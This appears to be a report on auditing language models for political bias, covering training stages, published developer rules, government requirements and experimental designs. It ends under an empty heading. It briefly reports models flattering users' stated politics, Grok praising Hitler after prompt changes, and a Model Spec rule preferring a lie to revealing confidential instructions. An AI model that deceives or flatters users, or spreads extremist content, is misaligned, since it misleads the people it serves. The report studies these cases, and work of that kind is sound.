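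The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B after each stage of its training, since the developer has released all the versions. The base version showed bias on 17.8% of the prompts and deep bias on 9.8%. Training on example answers raised the total to 35.8%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 46.2%, and a last stage that rewards answers with checkable results raised it to 51.5%. Almost all of the increase was in shallow bias, and deep bias reached only 12.6%.

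These figures don't contradict Bladon and Bent's, because the two studies measure different things. Vo and colleagues measure how often a model repeats an answer, whatever the answer is, so a model that always picks the monarch butterfly counts as biased without favouring any group. Bladon and Bent measure which country a model prefers, and they did not test Olmo. Itzhak and colleagues studied a third thing, cognitive biases, which they traced mainly to the base model.

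The share of deep bias can also stay steady while some of the individual biases change after pretraining. Vo and colleagues compared the base version with the version trained on example answers. The two had the same favourite answer only 62% of the time among the trained version's deepest biases, and 21% of the time among its shallowest.

The growth in shallow bias fits the idea that post-training makes models more certain. The bias grew on low-stakes prompts that asked for a random choice. Raters had little reason to prefer one answer to another on these prompts, which suggests that a model can narrow its answers without learning anyone's opinion. The same narrowing on political questions could turn a slight lean into a firm one, even if the raters had no shared politics.

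Testing each of Olmo's released versions on Bladon and Bent's scenarios would come closest to a direct comparison, and Bladon and Bent name such staged versions as the obvious next step. Qwen's preference for China already shows that a persistent bias need not begin in pretraining. The preference survived new wordings and invented countries, which is roughly what Vo and colleagues mean by "deep", but the base version showed no sign of it.

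## When developers or governments choose the values on purpose

Bladon and Bent couldn't tell whether anyone at Qwen's developer wanted the model to favour China. To establish a deliberate choice, a researcher needs evidence of the choice itself, such as a document, an instruction or a law. Developers have several ways of putting chosen values into a model, and outsiders can see some of them much more easily than others:

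| Method | What the developer does | Trace it leaves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Trains the model towards answers that fit a document | The document, and changes in the model's answers | Anyone, if the developer publishes the document |
| Instructions to raters | Tells raters what to prefer | The instructions and the ratings | The developer and the raters, and others if it publishes them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT |
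| System prompt | Places a text before every conversation | The text, and answers that change when the text does | The developer, and users if it publishes the text |
| Filter | Removes training documents, or blocks certain questions and answers | Gaps in the data, or stock refusals | The developer; users see a blocked answer but not the rule behind it |
| Legal requirement | Uses any of these methods to comply with a law | The law, and any records of compliance | Anyone can read a published law, but usually not how the developer complies |

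System prompts are the easiest to study, because a researcher who has the text can run the same model with and without it. Training mixes written principles with everything else a model learns, so their effect is much harder to isolate.

Users can't reliably discover a model's instructions by asking it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, notes that users may be unaware of system messages. If an instruction is explicitly confidential, OpenAI would rather the model refuse to answer than lie, but would rather it lie than reveal the instruction. The model may not lie to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential.

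### Rules that companies publish

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The latest update listed in its *Model Release Notes*, from 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, among other things. Each rule has a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models cannot override the highest rules, most of which prohibit dangerous help, but they can override defaults such as objectivity. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only an explicit instruction should change the objectivity default, so that any shift in a model's factual stance stays visible.

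The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the spec already included a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A user should therefore be able to get the best socialist or nationalist case for a policy. But OpenAI doesn't want a model to change its own stance just to agree with a user.

One of its examples is a user who asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president. In OpenAI's recommended answer, the model says that it has no political beliefs and tries not to pick sides. An auditor who asked about presidential approval should therefore get a non-answer instead of the near-certain approval of Joe Biden that text-davinci-003 gave.

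Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer an opinion.

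Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also lists character traits that the company has trained models to have since early 2024. The training rewards responses that are closer to these traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides.

These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but weaker evidence of how their models behave. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and that training can accidentally teach a model to act against it. Törnberg and Schimmel found that six models, including GPT-5, gave much more Republican answers to a user who claimed to be a conservative Republican. If GPT-5's answers were sycophantic, they broke OpenAI's rule, but they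 may have followed the rules if the model treated the user's introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic tested six models in November 2025 using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. Each pair contained two requests for help with opposing positions, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Newer models have since replaced all six.

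| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because Claude had a system prompt that called for much the same behavior that scores well on the test, and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is.

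The choice of judge matters less than one might expect. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the same responses, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human judges doing a similar task agreed 85% of the time. However, two AI judges can miss the same problems. The judges also differed in some cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

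A model can score high on Anthropic's test and still lean politically, because the test measures how well the model serves people on each side, not which answers it picks in a survey. It can write equally good essays for both parties but pick the Democratic answer when a survey makes it choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models that Törnberg and Schimmel found closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most of Pew's questions.

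OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that the company never defined "bias". The test checks whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. A model could avoid all of these and still be closest to one demographic group, so neither company's test can confirm or refute a survey audit's result.

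### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the assistant had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In early July it added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI removed the line. The company later attributed the posts mainly to outdated instructions that a software update had brought back into use, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. A published prompt may therefore not contain every instruction that matters.

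The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under different versions of its system prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Comparing versions of a prompt comes much closer to isolating a developer's choice than comparing models from different companies. The mixed shifts also show how imprecisely a system prompt can steer a model's answers.

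xAI's changes also did not give later versions of Grok a clear conservative lean. When Aldahoul and colleagues put users' political questions to Grok 4.1 Fast, the judges still labelled more of its responses liberal than conservative. Someone who inferred xAI's intentions from that result alone would probably be wrong.

### What governments require

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard for these rules requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them in testing. The rules and the standard are public, but a provider's question bank and filters usually are not, so a user in China sees only that the assistant has changed the subject.

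The rule proves that the government wants certain values in Chinese assistants, but any particular answer may not result from the rule, because training text and raters could produce a similar one. Refusals are somewhat better evidence of the rule's effect, since a base model trained on ordinary Chinese web text is unlikely to decline a question in stock phrases.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows United States federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and obtain documentation from vendors, and gave them until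 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

Because this rule depends on intention, an audit that found a model closest to Democrats would not be enough to show a breach. A vendor could reply that the lean came from its training data. The order's idea of neutrality is also political, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right.

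The order may affect people who never use a government system. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* notes that changes companies make for federal buyers will probably reach their public products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But the campaign can't have started Anthropic's policy, since the company had been training Claude to have even-handed traits since early 2024.

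Companies' own rules also make exceptions for local laws. OpenAI promises that adapting its products to a country will not override most of the Model Spec, except where the law requires it. It also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of those laws.

### Do models share their creators' politics?

The study most often cited for deliberate influence is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, in which Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models from the United States, China, Europe, Russia, Israel and the Gulf. They asked each model, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, to describe 3,991 political figures rather than answer survey questions. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and had it rate, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person. The researchers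 also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for minority rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. The researchers compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The figures the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

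Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive values, and Grok 1.5 to those who emphasised national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was closer to domestic political priorities than Alibaba's Qwen. These differences fit what many people believe about the companies, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, which would be surprising if models simply reflected their company's politics.

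Such results can arise in several ways without anyone intending them. Comparing Chinese models tested in Chinese with American models tested in English changes the language as well as the developer, and each model's answers varied with the language. The comparison between regions has a milder form of the same problem, because the researchers tested each model only in the languages it supported. Developers in different countries may also collect different text and hire raters with different views. Waight and colleagues found that state-controlled media can influence even models whose developers have no connection to that state.

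In the two-step design, each model rated its own text, which adds another uncertainty. If one model rates a factual account of a dissident's arrest as negative and another rates it as neutral, their scores will differ even if they wrote the same account.

Buyl and colleagues argue that the differences between regions result from design choices as well as the text available in each language. That is plausible, but design choices need not be political. The researchers say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. If "reflect" in the study's title means that creators put their ideology into the models, the evidence does not fully support it.

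Teuken, a German model, is a more convincing case of intention because its developers said they wanted it to reflect European values better than models built mainly around English. When it answered in French and Spanish, it was an outlier at the progressive end of the researchers' map, which suggests only that the developers' choice may have had an effect.

### Choosing a rule without choosing a group

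Even a documented choice may not settle whether a model imposes one group's values, because a developer can choose a rule whose side effect is closeness to that group. Hedging is the clearest example. If a company trains its assistant not to take sides on abortion, a survey audit may find the assistant closest to moderates, even though the company may never have considered what moderates think.

The difference would show if opinions changed. If most moderates came to support abortion rights firmly, an assistant trained not to take sides would stay in the middle and no longer be close to them, while one that a company kept training to match moderates would move with them.

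A developer's rule that a model must be accurate can have the same kind of side effect. For example, a survey might ask two yes/no questions of fact for which the evidence supports "yes". On the first, about climate, 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives say yes. On the second, about nuclear power, 50% of liberals and 70% of conservatives do. An accurate model answers yes to both, so it agrees with an average of 65% of liberals and 55% of conservatives. If the survey instead had three questions like the nuclear one for each question like the climate one, the averages would be 57.5% of liberals and 62.5% of conservatives. The model follows the same rule and gives the same answers in both surveys, but it is closer to liberals in the first and to conservatives in the second.

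Rules that call for accuracy or balance still require value judgments. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide where consensus exists. Many religious conservatives will think an assistant has taken a side if it treats same-sex marriage as a settled right, and many gay users will think so if it presents the matter as an open debate. A developer can also adopt a rule because it knows whom the rule will favour, then defend it as simply accurate or balanced. The rule's wording wouldn't show this motive, but internal discussions might.

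Even declining to judge expresses a value. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI presents this as respect for intellectual freedom, but someone who thinks nobody should sell tobacco would see it as a moral position. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that it is naive or disingenuous to think a model can give "important context" without entering the controversy.

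### Does publishing the rules make them legitimate?

Every assistant has to respond somehow to a question about abortion, so the alternative to a published rule is often an unpublished one. OpenAI argues that a public document lets people tell an error from an intended behaviour and object to either. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, says in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compares AI developers to the press, whose freedom liberal democracies protect without requiring neutrality. De Bie would protect the freedom of AI in a similar way and use regulation to prevent monopolies. On this view, a developer may openly give a political outlook to its assistant, provided that people can choose a different one.

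The comparison with newspapers is weakest where people can't choose their assistant, for instance because their school or employer requires a particular one. Most users will also never read a document as long as the Model Spec. Newspaper readers often know a paper's politics before they buy it, but an assistant's outlook may show only in what it emphasises over hundreds of conversations. De Bie himself warns that effects that look small in isolation could become substantial when so many people use the same systems.

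Publishing the rules also doesn't give the public a vote on them. OpenAI invites feedback and says it has made many changes in response, but its own staff approve the final text. People who object to a rule can complain, override it if it is a default, or stop using the product.

The argument for openness is therefore strongest for defaults that users know about and can change. A published default affects users who don't know about it just as a secret one would. Publication still helps those users indirectly, because a journalist or regulator can find the default, test whether the model follows it and challenge the company.

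## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an audit finds that a model is closest to moderates. To use invented numbers, suppose also that a model that habitually hedges would produce this finding with a probability of 0.8, and that a model on which somebody had imposed a group's values would produce it with a probability of 0.4, because those values might just as well be liberal or conservative. The finding then favours hedging over imposition by two to one. An auditor who had thought these the only possible explanations, and equally likely, should now give hedging a probability of two thirds.

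If the auditor already had a leaked document that made imposition three times as likely as hedging, the finding would lower those odds to 3 to 2, and imposition would still be more likely. But the finding itself is evidence against imposition, although people tend to read it as evidence for it. If a scoring artifact would also produce the finding with a probability of 0.8, as hedging would, the finding doesn't help the auditor choose between the artifact and hedging.

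Auditors therefore need tests for which the explanations predict different results. Some of these tests need only the model's answers:

| Explanation | Shuffle the options | Score artificial answerers | Resample questions and redraw groups | Allow neutral and open-ended answers | Ask questions on which the group stands apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artifact | Average answers are nearly even, or the closest group changes | At least one has the same closest group | The most divided group tends to win again | Written answers may give another ranking | Model doesn't follow the group |
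| Choice of questions and groups | Little change | Result varies with the questions | Closest group changes | Little change | Model doesn't follow the group |
| Hedging | Little change | The always-middle answerer has the same closest group | Groups that often pick the middle win | Lead shrinks or moves when the model must take a side | Model picks the middle |
| Training data | Little change | No match needed | Lead persists | Same side in every format | Model follows, if the group's views dominate the text |
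| Raters | Little change | No match needed | Lead persists | Same side in every format | Model follows, if the group did much of the rating |
| Deliberate choice | Little change | No match needed | Lead persists where the rule applies | Same side, unless the rule is to stay neutral | Model follows, if the developer aimed at the group |

Training data, raters and a deliberate choice predict much the same answers from a finished model. Separating them takes evidence about how the developer made it:

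| Explanation | Compare base and post-trained versions | Change data or raters and keep the rest | Read instructions and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artifact | Closest group changes with the model's certainty | Ranking depends on how spread out the answers are | Nothing relevant |
| Choice of questions and groups | Both versions' results depend on the questions | Results still depend on the questions | Nothing relevant at the developer |
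| Hedging | Neutral answers usually increase | Fewer neutral examples reduce the closeness | Rules or examples that favour balance |
| Training data | Base version already leans | New text moves the answers | Skewed sources, no political aim |
| Raters | Lean appears with training on ratings | New raters move the answers | Raters with shared views, no instruction to apply them |
| Deliberate choice | Lean usually appears in post-training | A new rule moves the answers | A document that states the aim |

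A developer can also act deliberately by filtering the text or picking the raters. Someone would then have to read the records to tell the bottom row from one of the two rows above it.

### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the answer options costs little more than the original audit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about $200 querying OpenAI's models for their whole study, testing at most 50 orders of the options per question. For other models, they generally tested every possible order, with a cap of 5,000 for the longest questions.

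For questions answered on an opinion scale, an auditor should also list the options in both forward and reverse order and check that the model picks the same answer each time. If the closest group changes with the order, as it did for three of the nine models in OpinionQA, the audit hasn't shown that the model is consistently closest to any one group.

### Answerers without opinions

An auditor can run the scoring formula on invented respondents that have no opinions, such as one that spreads its answers evenly across the options, one that always picks the middle option, and one that always gives the population's most common answer. If the group closest to the model is also the group closest to one of these respondents, the model's closeness to that group may not come from its opinions.

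In the following invented example, three groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Liberals' answers split 30%, 45%, 15%, 5% and 5% across the options. Moderates' split 10%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and conservatives' 5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The most common answer overall is option 2. The model's distribution is 10%, 35%, 35%, 15% and 5%. OpinionQA's formula gives these scores:

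| Answerer | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.763 |
| Even spread | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.838 |
| Always the middle | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.713 |
| Always the population's most common answer | 0.825 | 0.725 | 0.563 |

The model is closest to moderates, but so are two baselines that ignore the question, one that spreads its answers evenly across the options and one that always picks the middle option. The model's closeness to moderates therefore needs no further explanation. Its lean toward liberals does, because the model is closer to liberals than to conservatives, while both baselines are closer to conservatives than to liberals. An auditor who checked only which group was closest would miss this lean.

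The answerer in the last row counts every person equally, but it is still closest to liberals because the most common answer to this question is also the liberal one. A model that had learned only majority opinion would therefore look liberal on a survey with many such questions.

Medical researchers call a check of this kind a negative control. If vaccinated people in a study also break fewer bones than unvaccinated people, the two groups probably differ in something besides the vaccine. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, a control should have no causal link to the thing under study but should be subject to the same bias. Political scientists and economists use a similar check called a placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes it as a search for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold.

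Artificial answerers meet the requirement of no causal link because they are built without using anyone's opinions. But each one has only some of the biases that affect a real model. The even spread can reveal the advantage of divided groups, but to detect the effect of a preference for the letter A, the auditor would need an answerer that always picks A.

The paper *Negative controls* warns that a control can miss a bias or point to the wrong one, and that opposing biases can cancel out. In an audit, the formula might favour conservatives while the model's answers favour liberals, so that no group is clearly closest and neither effect seems to exist. If an artificial answerer is closest to the same group as the model, that doesn't prove the model's result is an artifact, because a model that had learned moderates' opinions perfectly would also be closest to moderates.

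Comparing a model with random choice can show that a result is less impressive than it sounds. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) scored 21 combinations of models and scoring rules on 125 items, each with one answer that fitted a salience criterion and another that fitted a Bayesian criterion. An earlier version of the finding was that models' scores fell outside the range between the two criteria. They did, but so did the score for random choice. Eight of the 21 combinations could not be distinguished from random choice, though with so few items this doesn't show that they matched it.

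It also helps to know how high a score a real match would get. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reproduce the correlations between groups' opinions on different questions, such as whether groups with high average support for one policy also have high support for another. When World Values Survey respondents were randomly split into two halves, the correlations in one half matched those in the other at 0.999, while shuffled answers scored about zero. A small model that answered in the role of ten groups scored 0.158. OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group trained on Reddit posts by its members, scored 0.090, even though training had brought every version closer to its group on individual questions. A model can therefore come closer to groups' answers on individual questions without reproducing the correlations between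 them.

### Other questions, groups and formats

Resampling questions in batches and redrawing the groups require no new answers from the model. If liberals are closest to the model in 60% of the resamples and moderates in 40%, it is fair to report a tie. One simple way to redraw the groups is to split each leading group by religion or education and check whether both halves stay ahead. A harder test is to repeat the audit with another pollster's survey, because resampling can't add topics that the original survey left out.

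To test for hedging, an auditor can ask the same questions in three formats. One makes the model choose a side, one also offers "it depends" and "no preference", and one lets it write freely. If hedging is why moderates came out closest to the model, they should no longer be closest when it has to choose. If the model takes the same side in all three formats, hedging can't explain why it takes that side. A lean that appears only under a forced choice may be real, but few users would encounter it.

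The auditor can also instruct the model to hedge more or less. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China on the question of who had acted more justifiably fell by more than half, from 3.09 to 1.37 in log-odds. Qwen still favored China by odds of about 4 to 1.

### Questions on which the group stands apart

When only a model's answers are available, the strongest test is to see how it answers questions on which the group disagrees with its usual allies, the population as a whole and the middle option. The eleventh question in the example of groups L, M and R was of this kind, and it distinguished majority rule from rule by M.

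Take people who live on farms, who were closer to the models in the European audit than people in big cities. They usually answer like other country people. Suppose that on some questions, for instance about crop prices, their most common answer is "strongly support", while "oppose" is the most common among other country people and in the population. A model that answers "strongly support" is doing what farmers do, and none of the other explanations predicts it. Here are invented results for two models, both closest to farmers on an ordinary survey, on 30 such questions with five options each:

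| The model's answer matches | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 21 | 4 |
| Other country people and the population | 5 | 17 |
| The middle option | 2 | 7 |
| None of these | 2 | 2 |

A model that picked at random would match farmers on about six questions. P matches farmers when they disagree with the people they usually agree with, but Q doesn't, so farmers were probably the closest group to Q because they share most of their opinions with other people.

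Among thousands of survey questions, farmers will seem to differ from everyone else on some only because the pollster happened to reach unusual farmers. The auditor should therefore choose questions using half of the respondents and check the difference in the other half. The auditor should also exclude questions of fact, since farmers may differ from everyone else about soil because they are right, and an accurate model would agree with them. Finally, the auditor should run the same test on other groups. If P follows teachers and pensioners just as closely on the questions where those groups differ from everyone else, farmers have no special influence.

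The questions should include some on which the group is more supportive than its allies and some on which it is less supportive. Occhipinti and colleagues found that describing an annotator in the prompt pushed a model's ratings in one direction, regardless of what the annotator's group thought. On politeness, where the models' ratings averaged 0.38 and people's 0.58, larger upward pushes generally brought the ratings closer to the group's, but on offensiveness they moved the ratings further away (a correlation of −0.93). Similarly, a model that merely agreed with everything would follow farmers on every question where they are more supportive than their allies, and on none where they are less supportive.

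Moderates are the hardest group to test because they seldom differ from other groups in this way. An auditor might have to write new questions, such as whether to accept a tax rise in return for stricter border controls, and survey people to find compromises that moderates accept and both sides reject. Even then, a model that generally favored compromises would seem to follow moderates.

In the opening example, the audit favoured hedging over imposition by two to one. Suppose the model then follows moderates on most of their departures. Suppose also that, given that moderates came out closest in the audit, the probability of this new result is 0.05 if the model hedged and 0.6 if somebody imposed a group's values. The new result favours imposition by 12 to 1, and the two results together favour it by 6 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only because the second pair of probabilities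 takes the first result into account. Repeating the original audit with similar questions would add almost nothing, since whatever produced the first result would probably produce it again.

Even a perfect score shows only that the model tracks the group. P might follow farmers because farming magazines supplied most of the training text about crop prices, because the raters grew up on farms, or because the developer wanted to sell to farmers. Farmers and the model might also have learned their opinions from the same magazines, in which case neither follows the other. All of these explanations fit the model's and farmers' current opinions, so researchers would have to change what goes into its training to tell them apart.

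### Comparing stages and changing the ingredients

If a developer has released both a base model and its post-trained version, comparing them takes little more work than a second audit. Both models need the same prompts, or a difference between their answers may come from the wording. Bladon and Bent had put a sentence about valid perspectives on both sides before the chat models' questions but not before the base models'. They then retested two of the seven pairs, first with the sentence in both prompts and then with it in neither, and the measured shifts changed by at most about 0.3, a tenth of Qwen's shift. An auditor should also sharpen the base model's probabilities, since greater certainty alone can change which group is closest.

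Researchers can see how post-training changes a model's answers by testing versions saved during the process. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. It put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to the saved versions, and GPT-4o classified each written answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The same base model's answers shifted in different directions depending on the example answers used to train it. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, barely changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

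The examples differed in the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. A developer who chose WildChat to make a model more helpful would also have taught it to hedge, and an auditor might then find the model closest to moderates.

Further training on two popular sets of preferences hardly changed the models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly took the same side and differed in style. So they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one version with the supportive answers marked as better and another with the labels reversed. Both versions were trained on the same prompts and answers, so any difference between them must come from the labels or from chance variation between training runs.

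The effect depended on the training method. With PPO, the reward-based method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the Llama model's support for immigration changed by 0 points under one set of labels and by −2 under the other. With DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, support rose sharply when the labels favoured it, but reversing the labels moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. If an experiment changes the raters and finds no effect, a strong penalty may be the reason, so the result is little evidence about the effect of raters when the penalty is weak.

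In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied whose ratings the models were trained on. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers about gender-related subjects, then trained seven models separately on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Each difference appeared only in the quality that the raters had rated.

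This is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model even when nobody intends it. But the study measured tone, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show that any model came closer to liberals' opinions. With about three raters per answer, the contrasting groups probably didn't rate exactly the same answers. How the study handled disagreement between raters also mattered more than their gender. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than training on the majority's verdict.

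A test of one group's influence would combine these designs. Researchers would collect ratings from liberals and conservatives on 40 political issues, pick 20 issues at random, reverse the liberals' ratings on those issues and retrain the model. They would then do the same with an equal number of conservatives' ratings. If the model's answers changed sides on 14 of the 20 issues when the liberals' ratings were reversed, but on only three when the conservatives' were, then liberals' opinions would have influenced its answers much more. Because the researchers picked the issues at random, neither the facts nor a shared source could explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

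The result would still not show intent. Liberals might have more influence because they agree with one another more, or because the model had already learned from its training text to lean toward their views.

### Reading the instructions and records

Documents can show whether a developer intended to favor a group's values. They include instructions to raters, drafts of rules, reasons for filtering a source, and messages about a test result that someone found too conservative. Their dates matter because a rule could have caused a shift in the model's answers only if staff wrote it before the shift, and a later rule may only describe the change.

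Documents can't show that a choice had the intended effect. A company's raters might have ignored an instruction to favour one party, for example. An auditor who finds such an instruction should ask for a version of the model trained without it. The absence of a document is also weak evidence, since managers can express a preference in a meeting or hire people who share it.

### When several causes act together

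These explanations don't exclude one another. A model might have learned a slight lean from its text, become more certain during post-training and also hedge on the topics that its developer worried about. The aim is then to find out how much each cause contributes, and that can be impossible to state as a single share. Here is an invented experiment that trains four versions of a model and measures how far liberals lead conservatives in closeness:

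| | Balanced raters | Mostly liberal raters |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced text | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Left-leaning text | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Liberal raters add 0.02 to the lead when the text is balanced and 0.06 when it leans left, perhaps because training on ratings strengthens a slight lean. Averaging the two figures attributes 0.04 each to the raters and the text, but a developer who wants to shrink the lead needs to know that either replacing the raters or balancing the text would alone remove three quarters of it.

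It is tempting to skip the experiment and calculate each group's share from the finished model's answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tried something like this. They had models rate how harmful various claims were, once as a man, once as a woman and once from a neutral position. If the neutral answer is a mixture of the other two, the men's share of it is

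*q* = (neutral average − women's average) / (men's average − women's average)

With averages of 2 for men, 4 for women and 3.5 for the neutral position, *q* is 0.25. If the neutral average were 4.5, *q* would be −0.25, which isn't a possible share. Of 64 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic, only 20% produced neutral answers that could be a mixture. In the rest, the neutral answer was more extreme than both the man's and the woman's. So at least for these models from 2023 and 2024, the default position often could not be any weighted average of the groups that the model could imitate.

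### What outsiders can test

Anyone who can query a closed model can shuffle options, score artificial answerers, resample questions, vary the format and look for questions that one group answers differently from the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this kind of query access black-box access and argues that it is the least an auditor should have. It is the weakest form of access to a trained model, but it provides evidence about the system people actually use.

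OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most probable next words, so they had to estimate the probabilities of any missing option letters. Where a company hides probabilities altogether, an auditor has to collect many written answers instead. Companies also update their models, and Neumann and colleagues cite a finding that two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed on 27% of multiple-choice answers to OpinionQA's questions. If a company updates the model between the original run and the shuffled one, the change could look like bias towards certain letters, so an auditor should use the same version for both runs or alternate between them.

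The remaining tests on a closed model need its developer's help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from access to information about its development, such as data, documentation and internal test results. Information about development is probably more useful for finding out whose values a model follows, because weights don't record who rated an answer or why someone wrote a rule. An outsider with only the weights could train the model further on altered opinions, but that would show how the model responds to new training, not what caused its present answers.

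Researchers can run the full set of experiments on open models whose developers publish their data and intermediate versions, such as OLMo. The results would show what can happen in training, but they may not apply to a company's model trained with different raters and rules. The company could test whether they do, without publishing its data, by retraining a smaller model to an outside auditor's design and giving the auditor that model's answers to score. The auditor would still have to trust the company's account of the training unless someone independent could watch the run or repeat it.

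## Whether a model's closeness to a group changes what users think

A survey audit can show that a model answers like liberals without showing that this affects its users. The leaning affects them only if it appears in ordinary conversations, people have such conversations, and these change either their views or the help they get.

### How often users meet a one-sided answer

Some of the leaning carries over into ordinary use. *IssueBench* found it in writing help, and Aldahoul and colleagues found it in replies to real political questions.

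But people rarely ask such questions. Aldahoul and colleagues started with 42,300 American conversations from the WildChat collection, and an AI classifier marked only 1,493 of them (3.5%) as political. In the shorter political conversations, which AI judges assessed, OpenAI's models took a side about a fifth of the time. If the longer ones were similar, fewer than one in a hundred of all the conversations contained a one-sided answer about politics.

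That figure is probably too low if we count values beyond politics. The classifier covered government, parties and public policy, so it would have missed questions about whether to baptise a child or move in with a partner. WildChat's users also aren't representative of the people who use assistants today.

### What an unsteered conversation does

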